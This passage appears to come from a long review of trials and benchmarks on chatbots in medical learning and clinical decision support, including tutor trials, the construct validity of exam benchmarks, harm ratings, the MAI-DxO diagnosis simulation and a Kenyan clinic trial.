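Chat logs showed that 61% of the students who used ChatGPT had it explain ideas or otherwise worked with it, while 9% had it do the work for them. The essays from that 9% scored 1.5 SD above the control group's when ChatGPT was available, but the same students scored 0.14 SD below the control group when they wrote unaided a week later. This group had only about seven students, who had chosen to work that way, so the comparison is weak evidence that delegating the essay harmed their learning. It does show that teachers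 can tell little about a student's own ability from work written with a chatbot.

### A tutor that lowered grades and one that raised scores

Two large trials reported in 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 30 instructors and 2,379 students at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025 (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*). They randomly assigned some of the instructors to add an AI tutor to their course websites. Among sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower. Across all courses, their grades were 0.29 SD lower, which was not significant at the 5% level. Students with access also participated much less in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions (−0.90 SD).

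Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 SD in mathematics among 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Teachers in half of the 48 classrooms used Google's tutor in two lessons a week for eight weeks. They introduced each topic, had pupils work in pairs with the tutor, and then led a class discussion. Google helped run the trial, but a separate organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used the tutor.

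| | Maryland | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Who led the use | Students, if they wished | Teachers, during lessons |
| How many used it | About 15% at least once | 69% for 12 hours or more |
| Kind of help | Direct answers by default | Guiding questions in 76% of messages, solutions in 2% |
| What the trial measured | Course grades | Score on an independent test |
| Effect | −0.37 SD | +0.26 SD |

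A tutor that gives students answers can spare them the effort through which they learn, whereas one that asks questions makes them work out the next step themselves. In the Maryland study, about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on a student's work. Only two instructors had the tutor set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term.

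But so few Maryland students used the tutor that its answers can hardly explain the lower grades. If it harmed only the 15% who opened it, their grades would have had to fall by about

0.37 / 0.15 = 2.5 SD

which is enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. About 40% of the users had only one session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the results are not believable as an effect of tutoring. The instructors with the tutor may have changed their courses in other ways. They may also have been stricter graders by chance, which is quite possible with so few instructors. The trial is better evidence that students ignore an optional tutor than that tutoring harms them.

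Students often make little use of AI tutors. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found that 96% of school pupils with access to the tutor Khanmigo tried it, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Teachers can raise use by building the tutor into the work they set. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD, mostly on supervised paper exams, when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. Because these were university students, the difference between Maryland and Sierra Leone is probably not that AI helps schoolchildren and harms university students.

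Stronger pupils gained more in Sierra Leone. If the same happens in medical schools, a chatbot could widen the gap between stronger and weaker students. A physiology trial could test the explanations for the Maryland and Sierra Leone results separately by giving every class the same chatbot and varying only whether the teacher led its use and whether the chatbot gave away answers.

### Noticing wrong answers

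Suppose a student puts 200 practice questions to a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. The student will meet about 10 wrong answers, and the number that slip past is

unnoticed errors = questions × error rate × (1 − share noticed)

Suppose a chatbot answers 200 questions and gets 95% of them right. A student who notices 30% of its 10 errors will believe 7 wrong answers, and one who notices 80% will believe 2. If the chatbot were right only 90% of the time, the more careful student would believe 4. Better checking can therefore matter more than several points of accuracy, which is what most physiology studies have measured.

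Doubting every answer is not a solution, because checking takes time. If the careful student also wrongly doubts 5% of the 190 right answers, that adds about 10 false alarms to the 8 real errors, so more than half of the textbook checks would confirm that the chatbot was right. Checking is still worthwhile if it takes a minute each time, and reading the page may teach the student something anyway.

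The number of chatbot errors students notice will depend on what they can check the answers against. A question bank with an answer key lets them identify every wrong choice, but not false statements in the explanation of a correct one. Students often work without such a key. Six of the 15 students interviewed for *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students* had ChatGPT write exam-style questions and explain the answers, so the questions, answers and explanations all came from the same system.

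Chatbots also tend to make errors where students are least able to spot them. The AMBOSS and Thai studies found that chatbots do worse on questions that people find hard. A student who would have got the anaemia question wrong is unlikely to object when a chatbot answers "iron deficiency".

Neither the Guwahati nor the Georgetown trial recorded how many false statements students read or how many they noticed. A physiology department could easily measure this by taking 40 chatbot explanations, planting one false mechanism in each of 10, and asking students to mark any explanation they would not trust. The results should include both the share of planted errors that students caught and the share of sound explanations that they rejected. Running the test with and without textbooks would show how much checking helps.

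### The chatbot's stated confidence

Students could save time if a chatbot's confidence showed which answers to check. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested 12 models on 655 exam questions, each worded three ways, for a total of 1,965. The models had to state their confidence in every option as a percentage. Their average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones.

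GPT-4o, one of the two most accurate models, had an average stated confidence of 64.4% when its answers were right and 59.0% when they were wrong. Its scores varied so much between questions that, if their distribution was roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen right answer would have a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-3.5's stated confidence was slightly higher when its answers were wrong.

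Omar and colleagues describe the problem mainly as overconfidence, which fits GPT-4 (84% average confidence, 66% accuracy) but not GPT-4o (63% average confidence, 74% accuracy), which was underconfident overall. A student deciding what to look up needs confidence scores that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and lowering every score by 20 points would not change that difference. Newer models have replaced most of the 12 models, and their confidence scores may be more informative.

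Students could also check an answer by asking the question again in a new conversation. This exposes answers that change, but some models repeat the same mistake every time, as in Gürses and Ceylan's anatomy test, and the repetition would falsely reassure a student.

### Checking and lost practice

Teachers who favour chatbots usually want students to check what they read. They can cite the trials in which students learned at least as much with chatbots as with ordinary materials, and they can argue that it is useful to get an explanation when no teacher is available. Checking can also be a learning exercise. In a Sri Lankan study, *Effectiveness and students’ perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education*, students particularly liked discussing the AI's output critically with a tutor. They rated their trust in its accuracy at 3.27 out of 5, which is reasonable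 for students who are expected to check it. The guided group did better on the test, but the difference was not significant (effect size 0.36, P = 0.144).

Other teachers fear that students will lose practice in reasoning, a concern that would remain even if chatbots were perfectly accurate. A student who reads an explanation of why over-breathing makes the blood alkaline has not practised working it out, and may mistake a clear explanation for their own understanding. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a general chatbot improved students' work while they used it but weakened their later work without it, a harm that purpose-built safeguards may reduce. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which software developers who learned a new programming library with AI scored substantially worse on an unaided test.

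In *Adoption, usage patterns, and perceptions of DeepSeek among medical interns*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 634 interns at a Chinese hospital and found that 36% had used DeepSeek for learning. Of these users, 28% said their main purpose was completing assignments, more than chose any other option. The survey can't show whether these interns skipped the reasoning or only had help with the writing.

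Students may learn more if they can use an AI tutor throughout than if they must first work alone to ensure they practise. In *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a trial with 334 university students, those with free access to an AI tutor scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to study alone before using it. The students with free access tended to consult the tutor when they got stuck. This is some evidence against the fear that chatbots deprive students of practice, but it comes from one experiment, and little can be inferred from it about a whole degree.

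With practice questions, the delay before using a chatbot can be shorter. A student can take a minute to write down an answer and a one-line mechanism before opening the chatbot, which keeps the practice in reasoning. The student can then compare this answer with the chatbot's reply and check the textbook if the two differ. The written answer is best left out of the prompt because it could influence the reply.

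## Studies of clinical use set against exam scores

A chatbot that can explain why over-breathing makes the blood alkaline may still be an unsafe adviser on a patient who is breathing too fast. The woman in the exam question is healthy, but a woman who arrives at an emergency department breathing fast and deeply may have diabetic ketoacidosis rather than a panic attack. In ketoacidosis, a shortage of insulin lets acids build up in her blood, and she breathes hard to clear carbon dioxide and limit the fall in pH. Her carbon dioxide and pH are then both low, which was option A, a wrong answer in the exam. She could die if a doctor diagnosed panic and sent her home.

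To get from exam scores to patient care, one has to assume that such differences don't matter. Besides supplying the facts and a right option, the examiner treats all wrong answers alike, although mistaking ketoacidosis for panic is far more dangerous than the reverse, which a blood test would soon correct. What matters to patients is closer to

expected harm = Σ (probability of each error × its severity)

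and two chatbots that both score 95% can differ widely on it.

### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what people claim it measures. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that medical tests for language models need evidence of construct validity. Some evidence exists for doctors' licensing exams, because researchers have compared scores with later professional success.

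Evidence that a test is valid can take several forms. Its scores may predict an outcome outside the test, such as the accuracy of diagnoses in real patients (criterion validity). Its questions may cover the field in sensible proportions (content validity). Systems that are better at the skill being tested should also rank higher on the test.

Alaa and colleagues checked MedQA against records from a large academic medical centre. They matched each question with ten doctors' notes that had the correct drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan, then tested seven models on the questions and the notes. They also reported each model's accuracy on the notes whose matching question it had answered correctly. The last column of the table, accuracy on the notes whose matching question the model got wrong, is calculated from their figures. For Biomerge, it is (0.36 − 0.57 × 0.49) / 0.43, or about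 19%.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, matching question right | Real cases, matching question wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

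Across these seven models, MedQA scores had effectively no correlation with accuracy on real cases (about −0.06), though the paper describes a modest one. Llama 3 ranked sixth on MedQA but first on the real cases, so a hospital that chose the model with the best exam score would have passed it over.

Within a single model, though, the questions were more informative than Alaa and colleagues suggest. They see little improvement from the third column to the fourth, but the third already includes the cases in the fourth, so it is fairer to compare the fourth with the fifth. Four of the models were 27 to 36 percentage points more accurate on real cases when they had answered the matching question correctly than when they had not. For those models, MedQA measured some knowledge that carried over to patients' notes.

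The drop from exam to hospital is also hard to interpret. MedQA questions come with answer options, which the notes lacked. A doctor may have chosen one of several suitable drugs, and GPT-4 often gave no answer at all on the notes, so its 28% probably understates its ability. The notes also contained many more medical concepts than the questions, often irrelevant ones, and MedQA had more questions about diagnosis than about treatment.

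In an earlier study, Hager and colleagues (2024) tested models based on Llama 2 on 2,400 real hospital cases of four common abdominal conditions, including appendicitis. The models diagnosed the cases less accurately than doctors did, and their answers changed with the order and amount of information they were given. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

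The problem extends beyond medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and language conferences, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

### When a member of the public asks

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's knowledge reaches the user by comparing models alone with people using them on the same medical problems. They gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any other source they liked.

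When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the people who used other sources.

Some users left out important details, and some didn't accept the chatbot's correct suggestion. An exam can't detect either failure, because the examiner describes the case fully and the chatbot's own answer is scored. The participants weren't ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more carefully or be too frightened to. The three models are also old. A newer one that asks more questions might get more of the medical history, but its exam score wouldn't show whether it does.

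Even when tested without a user, the models were much better at naming a condition (94.9% correct) than at deciding how urgently someone needed care (56.3%). Physiology questions rarely test judgments of urgency.

### Errors that could hurt someone

In *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared exam accuracy with the safety of written explanations. In April and May 2024 they gave two models 120 questions from an ophthalmology question bank. ChatGPT-4 got 99 right (82.5%) and Gemini Pro 1.5 got 59 (49.2%), while doctors using the bank averaged 73%. Three ophthalmologists then reviewed each model's explanations for 50 of the questions.

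| Share of the reviewers' ratings that found | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini Pro 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Some incorrect reasoning | 42.7% | 58.0% |
| Missing content | 42.7% | 30.0% |
| Possible harm | 36.7% | 44.0% |

ChatGPT-4 led by 33 percentage points on accuracy but by only 7 on possible harm, and the 7-point difference was not significant. Its serious errors included mistaking an infection inside the eye after surgery for ordinary inflammation and recommending a steroid injection instead of antibiotics, which could leave the patient blind. In other cases it chose the right option but added bad advice, such as discarding a flap of cornea that had come loose during laser surgery.

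The 36.7% is a share of ratings (55 of 150, three for each answer), although the paper treats it as a share of answers. The number of answers that at least two of the three ophthalmologists rated as possibly harmful depends on how often they agreed, and the scores by subject narrow it to between 9 and 26 of the 50. Even 9 would be too many for unsupervised use, but it would put the rate at 18%, about half the published figure.

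The reviewers may also have found errors that weren't there. In the paper's example of incorrect reasoning, a model explained that a thin cornea gives an artificially low reading of the pressure in the eye, which leads to an underestimate of the true pressure. The paper says the model should have written "overestimation", but the model was right, because a reading that is too low underestimates the pressure. The study also didn't have the same reviewers grade explanations written by doctors, so it is unknown how many faults they would have found in those.

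Missing content is even harder to judge. One answer correctly recommended a home vision test for a patient with macular degeneration but left out the usual vitamin supplements, which the question hadn't asked about. A student wouldn't lose marks for this omission in an exam, but a patient who relied on the answer might go without a useful treatment.

Omissions seem to be the main danger when models give open-ended advice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on 1,100 tasks based on primary care doctors' consultations with specialists. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit or harm, about three times each. Following the systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The specialised clinical tools did better than the general models. A multiple-choice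 exam can't reveal this kind of omission, because the examiner has already listed every action the candidate needs to consider.

*IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance in six models, all of which scored higher for harm by omission than for harm from their recommendations. The ranking of the models is less convincing, because Claude Opus did the grading and also received the best score for omissions. It may have deserved that score, but models tend to favour their own answers.

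Models could make fewer omissions by recommending more care, but this can raise costs. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, in a comparison of 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians recommended. Unnecessary scans can also harm patients by exposing them to radiation or leading to surgery for something harmless. A fair test therefore has to penalise unnecessary recommendations as well as omissions.

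HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer to clinical use than an exam does. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped write the criteria for grading the replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the best models had doubled their average scores within a year, but that their worst-case performance was about a third lower. The worst-case score uses the poorest of several replies to the same conversation. It matters because a patient usually sees only one reply and cannot tell whether it is typical.

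Even a low rate of unsafe replies adds up. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Draelos and colleagues in which four chatbots gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. If unsafe answers occurred independently, someone who asked 20 questions would have a chance of

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%, of receiving at least one from the safest chatbot, and 94% from the least safe. Real errors probably cluster in certain topics, so some patients would meet several and others none.

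### Cases in which the system has to ask

The strongest evidence that high scores reflect useful clinical ability comes from a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, had to gather the facts itself by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials.

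*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the experiment, which turned 304 published cases into simulations. Each simulation begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A gatekeeper language model with access to the full case reveals a finding only if the doctor or AI asks for it. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment. The simulation also adds up the price of the tests.

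MAI-DxO uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending and the fifth checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 on its own treated a reaction to antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

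| | Right diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 80% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

These results answer part of the objection to exams, because the systems had no answer options and had to decide what information they needed. Memory of the published cases is unlikely to explain the scores, since the systems did at least as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training text ended. The simulation also showed differences between systems much more clearly than an exam can. GPT-4o, which scored 88% on MedQA in the Vals AI table, solved only about half of these cases.

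The physicians in the earlier version had to work without search engines or textbooks, which made the comparison unfair. The *Science* paper tested them both with and without these resources. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that reference materials raised their score from 22% to 36%, still far below MAI-DxO's. However, the physicians were generalists, so the study shows that MAI-DxO is much better than a generalist working alone on cases that most generalists would refer to a specialist.

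A more serious gap in the 2025 version was that every patient had a disease to find, so Nori and colleagues note that they could not measure false positives. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and 5 have a dangerous cause. A system that detects 4 of the 5 and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others will produce about 100 false alarms, so only about 4 in 104 alarms will be correct. A system can therefore do very well on journal cases and still be a nuisance, or a danger, in an ordinary clinic.

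The *Science* study added more typical cases from an emergency department, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), these cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency visits. The system's score on these cases makes it much less likely that it is good only at rare diseases. But the cases are records of patients whom doctors and nurses had already questioned and examined.

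It is also easier to get information from the gatekeeper than from a real patient, who may forget to mention a medicine or hide their drinking. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language, and when someone orders a test that the original doctors never did, it generates a plausible result. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies had doubts about only eight and found none that gave away the diagnosis, so the simulation seems to be well made. But it can't show whether a worried person would give the system the same information, and Bean's experiment gives reason to doubt that they would. It also can't show whether patients would get better or worse after treatment. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

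### A trial in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial that measured patient outcomes. It included 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, provided the care. The trial randomly assigned the 103 officers to work with or without a language model that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes.

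NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) includes an officer's account of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer thought he had a cold, but an alert flagged his fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. A stethoscope exam revealed an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A fever alone can raise an infant's heart rate, so knowledge of physiology would not have been enough to find the defect without an examination.

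Across the whole trial, any benefit was too small to establish. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08) favours the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly lower without it.

The reversal is possible because the proportion of patients treated with the tool varied widely between clinics. One clinic treated 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another treated 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjustment compares officers within the same clinic, and the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The adjusted figure is better, but a result that depends so much on adjustment deserves some caution.

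Failures were also rarer than the researchers had expected. Even if patients of the same officer didn't tend to have similar results, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% only if the new rate were about 1.3% or lower. It could easily miss a smaller benefit. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. They found no sign of harm from the tool, but the trial couldn't rule out rare harms.

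The officers' notes did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers with the tool, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. Better notes may eventually lead to better care, or officers may partly have learned from the alerts to write down what they were already doing.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the most serious alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as somewhat or clearly unsafe. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The experts thought 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. As in Bean's experiment, people seem to have missed much of the benefit of correct advice. The review covered only alerts that appeared, so it can't show how often the tool failed to give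 an alert when one was needed.

### How much a physiology score adds

A test result is useful evidence of fitness for clinical work only if fit and unfit systems tend to get different results. Suppose that 99% of the systems fit for some clinical task would score above 90% on a physiology exam, and that 90% of the unfit ones would too. For a system that began with an even chance of being fit, a score above 90% would raise that chance only to

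0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 0.52

or 52%. A lower score would reduce it to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%.

The percentages are invented, but the imbalance is probably real. *First, do NOHARM* found potentially severe errors in widely used systems despite their strong results on tests of medical knowledge, so a hospital would learn very little from another high physiology score about how a system will behave with patients. The score also wouldn't help much in choosing between the leading products, because the best current models score about the same on medical exams.

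A low score matters because a system that can't work out what over-breathing does to the blood is poorly suited to interpreting a blood gas result. Evaluators should read the individual answers before rejecting the system, since models have also lost marks by leaving out the letter of their answer or losing track of a long list of questions. If the explanations show that the physiology is wrong, there is little point in a trial with patients.
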